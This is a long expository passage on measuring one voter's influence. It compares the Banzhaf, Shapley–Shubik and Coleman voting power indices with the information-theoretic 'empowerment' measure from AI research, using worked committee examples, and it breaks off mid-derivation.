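# Voting power indices and empowerment: measuring one person's influence on a collective decision

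## Two ways of measuring how much one person can change an outcome

A voting power index measures how much influence one member of a group has over the group's decisions. Lawyers and political scientists have used such indices to compare the members of county boards, the states in the US Electoral College and the governments in the Council of the European Union, where some members have more votes than others. Empowerment, a measure from artificial intelligence research, is the amount of control, in bits, that an agent (a person, an animal or a robot) has over what it will perceive next. The two measures use different mathematics, but both describe how much an individual could change by choosing differently.

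Some AI researchers propose systems whose objective includes the influence of the people around them. Such a system would avoid actions that leave a person with fewer ways to affect what happens to her, so it needs a number for each person's influence. This is fairly easy to calculate when she acts alone, by opening a door or switching on a lamp, but many choices take effect only through a group. When a tenant votes on her building's budget, the result would usually be the same whichever way she voted. If the system therefore scored her influence at zero, it would register no loss when the landlord took her vote away. Scoring her as though she decided alone would mean crediting every tenant in the building with the whole decision. Voting theorists have worked since 1946 on how to measure the influence of one vote among several.

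### Decision rules and decisive voters

A decision rule is a function that turns the members' yes or no votes into one collective yes or no. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) describes such a rule by listing its winning groups. A group is winning if a proposal passes when its members vote yes and everyone else votes no, and losing otherwise. The usual assumptions are that a proposal fails when nobody supports it and passes when everybody does, and that adding a supporter never turns a winning group into a losing one.

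Weighted voting is a decision rule in which members hold different numbers of votes and a proposal passes when the yes votes reach a quota. The standard notation gives the quota first and then each member's votes. In the UN Security Council, a proposal needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Napel notes that, if abstentions are ignored, this rule is equivalent to [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, …, 1]. The five permanent members and four others have a combined weight of 39, while all the members except one permanent member have only 38. Each Council member actually casts one vote, and the weights are a compact way of writing down which groups can win. Some rules, such as the one for amending the Canadian constitution, cannot be described by a quota and a set of weights.

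Even real vote totals can mislead. Napel gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and no one can pass it alone, so the member with 15% is in the same position as the member with 48%. For this reason, the indices start from whether a voter is decisive, meaning that switching her vote would switch the outcome, given how the others vote. How she votes does not affect whether she is decisive.

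A small committee will serve as the example from here on. The chair has 2 votes, members A and B have 1 vote each, and the quota is 3, which gives [3; 2, 1, 1]. A and B together have only 2 votes, so nothing passes without the chair, who therefore has a veto. The chair's own 2 votes also fall short, so the chair needs one ally. Three people can vote yes or no in eight ways:

| Pattern | Chair (2) | A (1) | B (1) | Yes votes | Outcome | Decisive |
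|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 4 | passes | Chair |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 3 | passes | Chair, A |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 3 | passes | Chair, B |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 2 | fails | A, B |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 2 | fails | Chair |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 1 | fails | Chair |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 1 | fails | Chair |
| 8 | no | no | no | 0 | fails | nobody |

The chair is decisive in six patterns, and A and B are each decisive in two. The chair's vote changes the outcome unless both others vote no. A's vote changes the outcome only when the chair votes yes and B votes no (patterns 2 and 4). If the chair votes no, the proposal fails whatever A does, and if the chair and B both vote yes, it passes without her.

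### Bits, mutual information and capacity

Empowerment rests on information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study communication lines. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a result that is certain has 0. Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

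I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X.

Suppose that X is the position of a light switch, up or down, and Y is the state of a lamp, lit or dark. The switch works, and a person sets it by tossing a coin. The lamp is then lit half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The switch's position determines the lamp's state, so H(Y|X) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the switch is dead and the lamp stays dark, H(Y) and H(Y|X) are both 0, and so is the mutual information. The mutual information is also 0 if the switch is dead and a neighbour turns the lamp on and off at random from another room. H(Y) is then 1 bit, but so is H(Y|X), because knowing the switch's position doesn't help predict the lamp's state.

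Now suppose that a loose wire makes the lamp light only half the time, at random, when the switch is up. It never lights when the switch is down. If the person still tosses a coin, the lamp is lit a quarter of the time and H(Y) is 0.811 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit when the switch is up and 0 when it is down, which averages 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 0.311 bits. The maximum is 0.322 bits, which she reaches by putting the switch up two-fifths of the time. The lamp is then lit a fifth of the time, H(Y) is 0.722 bits, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.4 bits.

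That maximum is the capacity of the channel from switch to lamp:

C = max I(X;Y), over all probability distributions p(x) of the input.

The capacity is 1 bit for the working switch, 0 for the dead one and 0.322 bits for the one with the loose wire. Mutual information depends on what the person does. If she never touches the working switch, the mutual information is 0, but the capacity is still 1 bit because it depends only on how the lamp would respond. Capacity also has a direction, from X to Y, because it presupposes that somebody is free to set X. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it can be positive simply because X and Y have a common cause.

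### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced empowerment in 2005. They wanted a single goal for artificial agents that would not need a new design for every task, and they noticed that animals, people and players of board games often seek positions with many options even before they know what they will do with them. Their rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". To make it exact, they treated the agent's actions as the input of a channel and the agent's later perceptions as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

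E = max I(A;S), over all probability distributions p(a),

where A is a sequence of n actions and S is the reading of the agent's sensors after the last of them.

When each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. In one of the 2005 examples, an agent on an endless grid moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays put at each step. After one step it can be in 5 different cells, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. After five steps it can be in 61, which gives 5.93 bits. A fixed box on the grid blocks some paths, so an agent next to it has slightly less than 5.93 bits. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the places where the box can end up also count.

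The number of available actions alone is therefore a poor measure of an agent's control. Klyubin and colleagues explain that an agent with a hundred actions has no control over the world if they all lead to the same perceived result, while an agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states has two futures to choose from. They also suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

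Empowerment measures what the agent could do. The maximum in the formula is taken over every way of choosing actions, including ways the agent would never adopt. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the early research, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that the agent need not follow the action frequencies that achieve the maximum. A woman who stays at home every evening behind an unlocked door has the same empowerment, as far as the door is concerned, as a neighbour who goes out. If someone locks her in, her empowerment falls, even though she spends her evenings the same way.

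Two features of the definition bear on voting. The first is that the channel ends at the agent's own sensors. In the grid example, an agent that can push the box but cannot perceive it gains no empowerment from the box and stays at 5.93 bits. *Empowerment*, a second 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, compares this with a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. By the same reasoning, a voter who never learned the result of a vote and never felt its consequences would have no empowerment over it. Applying the measure to voting therefore requires assuming that the voter observes the outcome.

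The other is what the agent knows about its circumstances. If the person with the loose wire can tell each time whether the wire is connected, she has 1 bit half the time and 0 bits the other half, an average of 0.5. If she cannot tell, she has 0.322 bits, because a dark lamp may mean that the switch is down or that the wire is loose. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, an agent that can tell its circumstances apart has, on average, at least as much empowerment as one that cannot. A voter is in a similar position, because the other votes determine whether hers makes a difference, and she may or may not know how the others will vote.

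### The invention of the voting power indices

Work on voting power is much older than work on empowerment. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would dominate the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. The first scientific treatment they know of is a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist. Penrose was thinking about the new United Nations and how much voting power each nation should have in a world assembly. He assumed that the other voters each vote yes or no at random, with equal probability. He defined the power of a vote as the amount by which the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, and stated that this amount is half her chance of being decisive. Hardly anyone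 took up the work, and the mainstream literature barely mentioned Penrose until the late 1990s.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik came to the subject from game theory. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), they warned that a legislative reform could conceal a bias that its drafters neither suspected nor intended, and they offered a way to find it from the rules alone. A year earlier, Shapley had published a general method for valuing a player's position in a cooperative game, and the Shapley–Shubik index applies that method to voting. The index is the share of all orderings of the voters in which a given voter, by joining those earlier in the ordering, turns a losing group into a winning one.

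The US Supreme Court ruled in 1962 and 1964 that each person's vote should as far as possible have the same worth, and weighted voting looked like one way to comply. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, criticised that solution in a 1965 article by counting the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the outcome by changing his vote. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) extended the count to the Electoral College. Banzhaf gave every combination the same weight, arguing that nobody can say in advance which ones will occur most often. He also distinguished the power inherent in the rules from a particular voter's ability to affect a particular election. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little political effect, but Banzhaf attributed this to how other citizens vote rather than to a fault in the system. Influence computed from the decision rule alone is usually called a priori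 power, while actual power is computed from the observed or predicted behaviour of the other voters.

The sociologist James Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, issued by the RAND Corporation in 1968 and published in 1971, separately measures how often a group can act, how often a member is decisive when a proposal passes (her power to prevent action) and how often she is decisive when it fails (her power to initiate action). In the three-member committee, the proposal passes in three of the eight voting patterns. The chair has a veto, so she is decisive in all three, and she is also decisive in three of the five patterns in which the proposal fails. A is decisive in one of the three passing patterns and one of the five failing ones.

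Napel describes both Banzhaf's and Coleman's measures as independent reinventions of Penrose's, and Felsenthal and Machover believe that Coleman did not know of Banzhaf's work either. But Banzhaf and Coleman both knew the Shapley–Shubik index and developed their own measures partly in opposition to it. Penrose was a geneticist, Banzhaf a lawyer and Coleman a sociologist, and the fact that all three came to count decisive votes is some reason to think it a natural thing to count. All three also assumed that all voting patterns are equally likely. Their agreement is no evidence for that assumption, and Penrose admitted that it does not correspond closely with the facts.

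Coleman objected that Shapley and Shubik treated a vote as a contest for a prize that the winners divide. In most votes there is nothing to divide, and the group is only deciding whether to act. Felsenthal and Machover call a voter's expected share of such a prize P-power and her influence over the outcome I-power. Shares of a fixed prize must add up to the whole prize, but influence over an outcome has no fixed total. For example, in pattern 2 of the committee the chair and A are each decisive, and in pattern 8 nobody is.

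## The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices

A voter's Banzhaf measure is the probability that she is decisive when all the others vote yes or no independently, each with probability one half. Every voting pattern is then equally likely, so her measure is the number of patterns in which she is decisive divided by the total number of patterns. In the committee [3; 2, 1, 1], the chair is decisive in six of the eight patterns and A and B in two each, so their measures are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

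The usual formula counts groups instead of patterns. Let v(S) be 1 if the group S is winning and 0 if it is losing, and let n be the number of voters. The Banzhaf measure of voter i is

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every group S that does not contain i.

The bracket is 1 when i turns S from a losing group into a winning one by joining it, and 0 otherwise. The two members other than the chair can form four groups: the empty group, A, B, and A with B. The chair turns all of them except the empty group into winning groups, which gives 3/4. A does so only by joining the chair alone, which gives 1/4.

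### What rescaling hides

The Banzhaf index is the set of Banzhaf measures rescaled to add up to 1. The committee's measures add up to 5/4, so dividing each by 5/4 gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Felsenthal and Machover report that Banzhaf's followers, not Banzhaf himself, introduced the rescaling. Banzhaf was interested in the ratio between two voters' power under the same rule, which rescaling doesn't change. The chair has three times A's power either way. Many later researchers used the index to compare one voter's power under two different rules, which is misleading.

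Suppose the committee raises its quota from 3 to 4, so that nothing passes unless all three members agree. A is now decisive only when the chair and B both vote yes, which has probability 1/4, so her measure is unchanged. The chair's measure falls from 3/4 to 1/4. A's Banzhaf index nevertheless rises from 1/5 to 1/3, because the total of the three members' measures is smaller.

The index and the measure can also move in opposite directions. Felsenthal and Machover consider a body with a quota of 3 in which three members have one vote each and a fourth has none. If the fourth member gets a vote and the quota stays the same, proposals pass more easily, and each original member's measure rises from 1/4 to 3/8 while her index falls from 1/3 to 1/4. *I-Power and P-Power*, by Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, gives an example of the reverse. In [9; 6, 4, 1, 1, 1], the largest member has a measure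 of 9/16 and an index of 9/19. If she permanently stops using one of her six votes, her measure falls to 8/16 but her index rises to 8/16, so someone who looked only at the index would conclude that she had gained power.

### The Shapley–Shubik index

The Shapley–Shubik index counts orderings of the voters, and the pivotal member of an ordering is the one who turns the losing group into a winning one. Three members can join in six orders:

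| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, A, B | 2, 3, 4 | A |
| Chair, B, A | 2, 3, 4 | B |
| A, chair, B | 1, 3, 4 | Chair |
| B, chair, A | 1, 3, 4 | Chair |
| A, B, chair | 1, 2, 4 | Chair |
| B, A, chair | 1, 2, 4 | Chair |

The chair is pivotal in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each, so their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Every ordering has exactly one pivotal member, and the indices therefore always add up to 1. The formula is

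φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every group S that does not contain i,

where s is the number of members of S. The second bracket is the same as in the Banzhaf measure, and only the weights differ. The Banzhaf formula has the same weight for every group. In the Shapley–Shubik formula, very small and very large groups weigh more than those of middling size. With five voters, the weight is 1/5 for the empty group and for the group of all four others, but only 1/30 for any particular group of two.

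Shapley and Shubik called their scheme of orderings "just a convenient conceptual device", not a description of how committees work. In a real ballot, voters may all vote at once. To measure influence over a vote, the index therefore needs an interpretation that doesn't depend on people joining in turn.

### Both indices as chances of being decisive

Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, showed that the two indices follow from different assumptions about how voters' probabilities of voting yes are related. He supposed that each voter votes yes with some probability between 0 and 1, every value being equally likely. Under his independence assumption, each voter has her own probability, unrelated to anybody else's. Since these probabilities average one half, each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, and her chance of being decisive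 is her Banzhaf measure. Under his homogeneity assumption, all voters share a single probability, because a proposal's popularity affects everyone's vote in the same way. A voter's chance of being decisive is then her Shapley–Shubik index.

The committee shows how this works. For a given p, the chair is decisive unless both A and B vote no, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². A is decisive when the chair votes yes and B votes no, which has probability p(1 − p). Setting p to one half gives the Banzhaf measures, 3/4 and 1/4. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives

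∫ (2p − p²) dp = 2/3 for the chair, and ∫ (p − p²) dp = 1/6 for A.

The same calculation works for any voting rule. The probability that a particular group of s voters votes yes and the other n − s − 1 vote no is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. The average of this over p is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the weight in the Shapley–Shubik formula.

A shared leaning makes agreement more common. Three voters who each flip a fair coin all vote yes one time in eight, but three voters with a shared unknown leaning all vote yes one time in four, and all vote no equally often. Each of the six mixed patterns has probability 1/12. A is decisive in two of them, so A's probability of being decisive is again 1/6.

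The total of 1 can also be explained without orderings or rescaling. For a given p, let h(p) be the probability that a proposal passes. If p rises slightly, h rises by that amount times the sum of all the voters' chances of being decisive. As p goes from 0 to 1, h also goes from 0 to 1, so that sum must average 1 under any decision rule. In the committee, the sum is 4p − 3p², which is 5/4 when p is one half and averages 1 over the whole range.

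Whether raising the quota from 3 to 4 increases A's influence depends on how people are assumed to vote. Her Shapley–Shubik index doubles, from 1/6 to 1/3, which is a real increase in her chance of being decisive if voters share a leaning. Under the old quota, she was decisive when the chair voted yes and B voted no. Under the new one, she is decisive when both vote yes, which happens more often with a shared leaning. If people instead vote as if by tossing fair coins, the two events are equally likely and A gains nothing.

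In weighted voting, both indices rank the members in the same order, as Napel explains. Under rules with more than one chamber, the rankings can differ. In an example that Napel takes from Straffin's later work, a proposal needs two of the four equal votes in one chamber and a majority in a second, where one member has two votes and three have one each. A member of the first chamber has a Banzhaf measure of 12/64, against 11/64 for a one-vote member of the second. The Shapley–Shubik index reverses their order, with values of about 0.093 and 0.105.

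### Success, luck and power

A voter's success is the probability that the outcome agrees with her vote, whether or not the vote was decisive. If all votes are independent fair coins, success is tied to the Banzhaf measure by an identity that Penrose stated in 1946:

success = 1/2 + β/2.

The voter is decisive with probability β, in which case the outcome is the one she votes for. The other voters settle the outcome with probability 1 − β, in which case her vote agrees with it half the time. Her probability of success is therefore β + (1 − β)/2 = 1/2 + β/2.

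The chair's success is 7/8, since she is on the losing side only in pattern 4, where she votes yes and both others vote no. A and B each have 5/8. These figures average over yes and no votes, which the committee's rule does not treat alike. A gets the outcome she voted for in two of the four patterns where she votes yes and three of the four where she votes no. Under a rule that treats yes and no alike, such as simple majority among an odd number of equal members, the identity also holds for a voter who always takes the same side.

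Penrose's original measure of power was β/2. In a 1952 booklet he doubled it, which made it equal to β. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae, apparently without knowing the work of Penrose or Banzhaf, looked for the rule under which a member whose vote counts the same as everyone else's would least often be on the losing side. Apart from a small difference in which voting patterns Rae counted, this is the rule that gives such a member the highest Banzhaf measure.

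The near-equivalence disappears once votes are related to one another. In 1980 Brian Barry, a political philosopher, asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky, and split success into two parts:

success = luck + decisiveness.

When all votes are fair coin tosses, luck is 1/2 for everyone and decisiveness is β/2, so voters differ only in their power. Barry also allowed some voting patterns to be more likely than others, in which case people can differ in luck too. Suppose that D has no vote on the committee but always wants what the chair wants. D gets her way in seven of eight cases, as often as the chair, but has no power. Now suppose that A always votes against the chair while B still tosses a coin. A is still decisive with probability 1/4, when the chair votes yes and B votes no, but she gets her way only in that case, so her success is also 1/4. D is far more successful than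 A, even though A has a vote. A measure of success alone would not distinguish D from the chair, and taking a vote away from someone as lucky as D might not lower her score.

### The axioms

Game theorists have also tried to justify the indices by listing properties that any reasonable measure should have and proving that only one measure has them all. Pradeep Dubey found such a list for the Shapley–Shubik index in 1975. It has four conditions:

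- Anonymity: a voter's index depends on her role under the rule and not on her name.
- Null player: a voter who is never decisive has an index of 0.
- Transfer: for any two rules, a voter's indices under them add up to the same amount as her indices under two combined rules, one in which a group wins if it wins under both and one in which it wins if it wins under at least one.
- Efficiency: the indices of all voters add up to 1.

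The proof builds every rule out of simple ones. If a proposal passes exactly when certain t voters all support it, the other voters have an index of 0 and the t voters have equal indices, which must each be 1/t by efficiency. The committee combines two such rules, since a group wins if it contains either the chair and A or the chair and B. A group that wins under both rules must contain all three members. By the transfer condition, the chair's index is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3, or 2/3, and A's is 1/2 + 0 − 1/3, or 1/6.

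In 1979 Dubey and Shapley proved a matching result for the Banzhaf measure. They kept anonymity, the null player condition and transfer, but replaced efficiency with the condition that the voters' measures add up to the number of times any voter turns a losing group into a winning one, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. When t voters must all agree, each then has 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ instead of 1/t. The chair's measure is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4, or 3/4, and A's is 1/2 + 0 − 1/4, or 1/4. Napel calls this scaling condition "admittedly artificial", and it is hard to see why anyone would accept it unless they already wanted to count decisive votes.

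These results correct Shapley and Shubik's claim, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, that any other way of dividing power among committee members would lead to logical inconsistency. They relied on Shapley's 1953 uniqueness proof, which Felsenthal and Machover point out does not carry over to voting. The proof requires adding games together, and adding two voting rules can produce a game in which a group is worth 2, which is not a voting rule. Dubey's proof avoids this problem by using the transfer condition, but Felsenthal and Machover do not find that condition compelling for a measure of voting power. Even a reader who accepts it still has to decide whether power should add up to 1, because the axioms do not settle this.

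### Influence and shares of a prize

In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) argue that it should not, at least for I-power, which is a voter's influence over the outcome. They begin with Coleman's point that after most votes the winners have nothing to divide among themselves. If a tenants' meeting votes for a new roof, the tenants who opposed it get the new roof too.

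The next premise is about voters' motives. Someone who cares about the content of a bill compares it with the status quo and votes accordingly. She needs no agreement with anybody, so she can have influence even in a secret ballot. P-power, the expected share of a prize, presupposes bargaining and binding agreements. Nobody could enforce such agreements in a secret ballot, because nobody would know who had kept them.

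Influence of this kind depends only on the decision rule, which determines which groups win but not what any voter would gain from winning. Gains may affect how people vote on a particular bill, but they vary by voter and by bill. One can use the rule and an assumption about how people vote to compute the probability that a given voter is decisive.

The final premise is that several voters can be decisive in the same vote, so their probabilities of being decisive need not add up to 1, and the sum is not the probability of any event. In the committee, the Banzhaf measures add up to 5/4 under the quota of 3 and to 3/4 under the quota of 4. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that the Banzhaf measure is the basic measure of influence, that the Banzhaf index is derived from it, and that the Shapley–Shubik index belongs to the study of prizes. In 1995 they had regarded the Shapley–Shubik index as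 the only reasonable one, but they reversed their position three years later.

A dispute about the European Union shows what happens when the two notions are mixed. In 1999, Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected to a calculation in which the Banzhaf indices of four Mediterranean governments in the Council of Ministers added up to about 0.32 when they voted separately, but only 0.247 when they voted as a bloc. They asked why governments would form a bloc that reduced their power. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the objection would be reasonable if the figures were shares of a prize, but they were rescaled chances of being decisive. Without rescaling, the bloc's measure is 0.355, while the four separate measures total 0.325. Felsenthal and Machover warn against reading 0.325 as the four governments' joint influence, since they can be decisive at the same time.

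Felsenthal and Machover find further support for the Banzhaf measure in a "strategic" measure that other researchers had designed to replace the usual indices. The strategic measure places possible policies in a space and compares the outcome's average distance from a voter's preferred policy with its average distance from the preferred policy of someone without power. Felsenthal and Machover prove that this measure equals the Banzhaf measure times a constant if the space is perfectly symmetric and if preferences and proposals are independent and uniformly distributed. The Banzhaf measure therefore also applies where voters care about how close the outcome is to what they want. However, the proof doesn't justify assuming independence, because independence is one of its premises.

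The premises about prizes are convincing for most legislation, but they do not establish that the Shapley–Shubik index measures shares of a prize well. Napel describes another candidate, the nucleolus, which is the division of a prize that makes the largest complaint of any group as small as possible. A group's complaint is the amount it could win by itself minus the amount its members receive. In the committee, the nucleolus gives the whole prize to the chair, because A and B compete to be the one ally the chair needs, and each can undercut the other until neither gets anything. A's share is 0 even though she is decisive a quarter of the time when all vote at random. This sharpens the distinction between influence and prizes, but it also leaves uncertain whether the Shapley–Shubik index is a good measure of either.

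### The case for the Shapley–Shubik index as influence

Turnovec and colleagues argue that an index's origin in game theory doesn't mean it must measure shares of a prize. The Banzhaf index can also be written as a way of dividing the gains in a cooperative game, and the Shapley–Shubik index can be defined without any gains. To define it this way, they order the members by how strongly they support a proposal, from most to least enthusiastic. If everyone votes yes down to some point in the ordering and no after it, the outcome always agrees with the pivotal member's vote. If all orderings are equally likely, a member's Shapley–Shubik index is her chance of being pivotal.

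Napel applies the same interpretation to political decisions. Many committees choose a policy from a range, such as the size of a budget, rather than accept or reject a finished proposal. In one example, a chair with two votes and three members with one vote each set a budget by simple majority, and each prefers amounts closer to her own ideal. The only amount that no other proposal can defeat is the ideal of the weighted median voter, the member whose votes complete a majority when votes are counted from the lowest ideal upwards. The chair is that voter unless her ideal is the lowest or the highest of the four. If all four draw their ideals independently from the same distribution, the chair is the weighted median voter with probability 1/2, which equals her Shapley–Shubik index. The other three members have an index of 1/6 each.

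The budget affects everyone and nobody divides it, yet the members' chances of being the median voter add up to 1 because there is exactly one median. This is a strong reply to the claim that only shares of a prize add up to 1. Here the Shapley–Shubik index measures influence over which policy the committee adopts, while the Banzhaf measure is about influence over whether a given proposal passes, which several members can have at once. Anyone choosing between the indices would need to know whether the committee's work is to choose a policy or to vote on given proposals.

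Turnovec and colleagues also question what a total other than 1 could mean. They interpret the sum of the Banzhaf measures as the average number of decisive members per vote, which is 5/4 in the committee. In their view, a committee's power comes from its authority to decide between a proposal and the status quo, and that authority stays the same whatever the quota. But each member's chance of changing the result depends on the quota, as the chair's did when the quota went up. A constant total is sensible for comparing members' shares of the committee's authority, but it leaves out how often each member can change the result.

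Straffin's homogeneity assumption offers a separate defence of the Shapley–Shubik index, since it makes the index a voter's chance of being decisive in an ordinary yes-or-no vote. Felsenthal and Machover accept that the index then measures influence, but they deny that it is truly a priori, because the voters behave like "identical clones". A shared leaning is indeed an assumption about the voters that doesn't follow from the decision rule alone, but so is independence. If 99 members have voted yes, someone who assumes independent fair coins must still give the hundredth member a one-half probability of voting yes, while someone who assumes a shared unknown leaning would raise it to 100/101.

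Data on real votes can show which assumption fits a particular group. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) studied 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals from the German Pirate Party's online platform, where members could pass their votes to other members. For each voter and proposal, they checked whether the votes she held were enough to change the result, then compared this with the predictions of both indices. The squared error, computed on average power at each number of votes held, was 0.903 for the Shapley–Shubik index and 1.320 for the Banzhaf measure. Both underestimated the power of voters who held many votes.

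Kling and colleagues then replaced the uniform distribution of leanings with one fitted to the party's members, who on average approved about 71% of proposals. The error fell to 0.627 when voters shared a leaning, but rose to 2.220 when each voter had a separate one. The shared leaning thus mattered more than the general tendency to vote yes. This result concerns actual power in one party, on a platform where proposals needed a minimum of support to come to a vote. It does not show that people designing a constitution should assume the same leaning for groups whose opinions nobody yet knows. Felsenthal and Machover defend the Banzhaf measure for that purpose, as a benchmark for comparing actual power.

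### Computing the indices

The direct way to compute either index is to go through every group of voters. With n voters, a computer can do this by counting from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 and reading the binary digits of each number as votes. The fifteen members of the UN Security Council have 32,768 voting patterns, and 27 governments have about 134 million. Fifty-one voters, one for each US state and the District of Columbia, have more than two quadrillion.

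When the numbers of votes are small integers, it is faster to count groups by their total votes than to list them. This is the generating function method, which Napel traces to Irwin Mann and Shapley's work on the US Electoral College in 1962. Each voter with w votes contributes a factor (1 + xʷ), and the coefficient of each power of x in the product is the number of groups with that total. For the chair's measure in the committee, the other two members give

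(1 + x)(1 + x) = 1 + 2x + x².

Of the four groups, one has no votes, two have 1 vote, and one has 2. The chair is decisive when the others have at least 1 vote but fewer than 3, so she is decisive for 3/4 of the groups. The Shapley–Shubik index requires tracking each group's size as well as its votes.

The method slows down when the numbers of votes are large and varied. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, discuss the exact computation of both indices, which is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions. No known algorithm solves these hardest problems in a running time that stays manageable as the input grows. They also prove that determining which of two weighted rules gives a voter more power, even without computing either value, is complete for a class called PP. This makes the comparison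 at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Anyone who wants to know exactly whether a change of rule has raised or lowered a person's influence has to make this comparison.

Sampling takes much less computation. To estimate a Banzhaf measure, a program tosses a fair coin for each of the other voters, checks whether the remaining voter is decisive, and repeats this many times. For the Shapley–Shubik index, it draws either a shared leaning before each round of votes or a random ordering of the voters. Kling and colleagues ran a million rounds for each vote on a standard desktop computer, enough to keep the standard error of an estimated probability at or below 0.0005.

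That is precise enough for a committee, but it may be useless for a voter who is rarely decisive. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the measure takes about 100/β rounds, which is a million rounds if the measure is one in ten thousand and a hundred million if it is one in a million. For large electorates with equal votes, researchers use approximate formulas instead.

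## Empowerment applied to a single vote

One person's vote, yes or no, can be the input X of a channel, just as the light switch was. The output Y is whether the proposal passes. Like the loose wire, the other votes determine whether that person's vote has any effect. To make the result comparable with the Banzhaf measure, we again assume that every other voter tosses a fair coin. The person's empowerment over the outcome then follows from the decision rule and the definition of capacity, without any data.

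### The effect of one vote on the outcome

Let a be the probability that the proposal passes whichever way she votes. If she votes no, it passes only in those cases. If she votes yes, it also passes whenever she is decisive, provided that an extra yes never defeats a proposal. Therefore

P(passes | she votes yes) − P(passes | she votes no) = (a + β) − a = β.

In the committee [3; 2, 1, 1], a proposal that A supports passes if the chair also votes for it, which happens half the time. A proposal that A opposes needs the votes of both the chair and B, so it passes a quarter of the time. The difference, 1/4, is A's Banzhaf measure.

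### When she can see the other votes

If she knows how the others have voted, nothing about the channel is uncertain. When she is decisive, her two possible votes lead to two different outcomes, which gives her 1 bit. When she is not, both votes lead to the same outcome and she has 0 bits. Her average empowerment is

β × 1 + (1 − β) × 0 = β bits.

The Banzhaf measure is therefore also an amount of information. The committee's chair has an average of 0.75 bits, and A and B have 0.25 bits each.

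The result is the same if she votes without knowing the other votes and learns them afterwards, together with the outcome. If she was decisive, she can work out how she voted from the outcome and the other votes. Otherwise, they give no information about her vote. But if the record she reads lists her own vote, the channel carries a full bit under any rule, even one that ignores her ballot. Anyone who applies empowerment to voting therefore has to leave the voter's own ballot out of what she perceives.

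### When she sees only the outcome

A voter who learns only whether the proposal passed has less empowerment, and the amount depends on a as well as on β. The simplest case is a rule that treats yes and no alike, such as simple majority among an odd number of equal members. If the others vote by fair coin flips, they pass the proposal regardless of her vote with probability (1 − β)/2, and defeat it regardless of her vote with the same probability. The outcome therefore disagrees with her vote with that probability, whichever way she votes.

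Such a channel carries the most information when she votes yes half the time. H(Y) is then 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains for someone who knows her vote is h((1 − β)/2), where h is the binary entropy,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Her empowerment is therefore

C = 1 − h((1 − β)/2).

When β is small, the argument of h is close to one half. For small x, h(1/2 − x) is about 1 − 2x²/ln 2, and setting x to β/2 gives

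C ≈ β²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72β².

A voter who is decisive one time in a hundred has 0.01 bits of empowerment if she can see the other votes, but only about 0.00007 bits if she cannot.

### A reversal

These two ways of counting can rank voters in opposite orders. Under simple majority among five, a member is decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 patterns, so β is 0.375. If she sees only the outcome, she has

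1 − h(0.3125) = 1 − 0.896 = 0.104 bits.

Under unanimity among three, a member is decisive when both others vote yes, so β is 0.25. This rule doesn't treat yes and no alike, and the formula above doesn't apply. If she votes no, the proposal always fails, and if she votes yes, it passes with probability 1/4. The capacity of a channel in which one input always gives the same result and the other changes it with probability s is

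C = log₂(1 + s(1 − s)^((1 − s)/s)).

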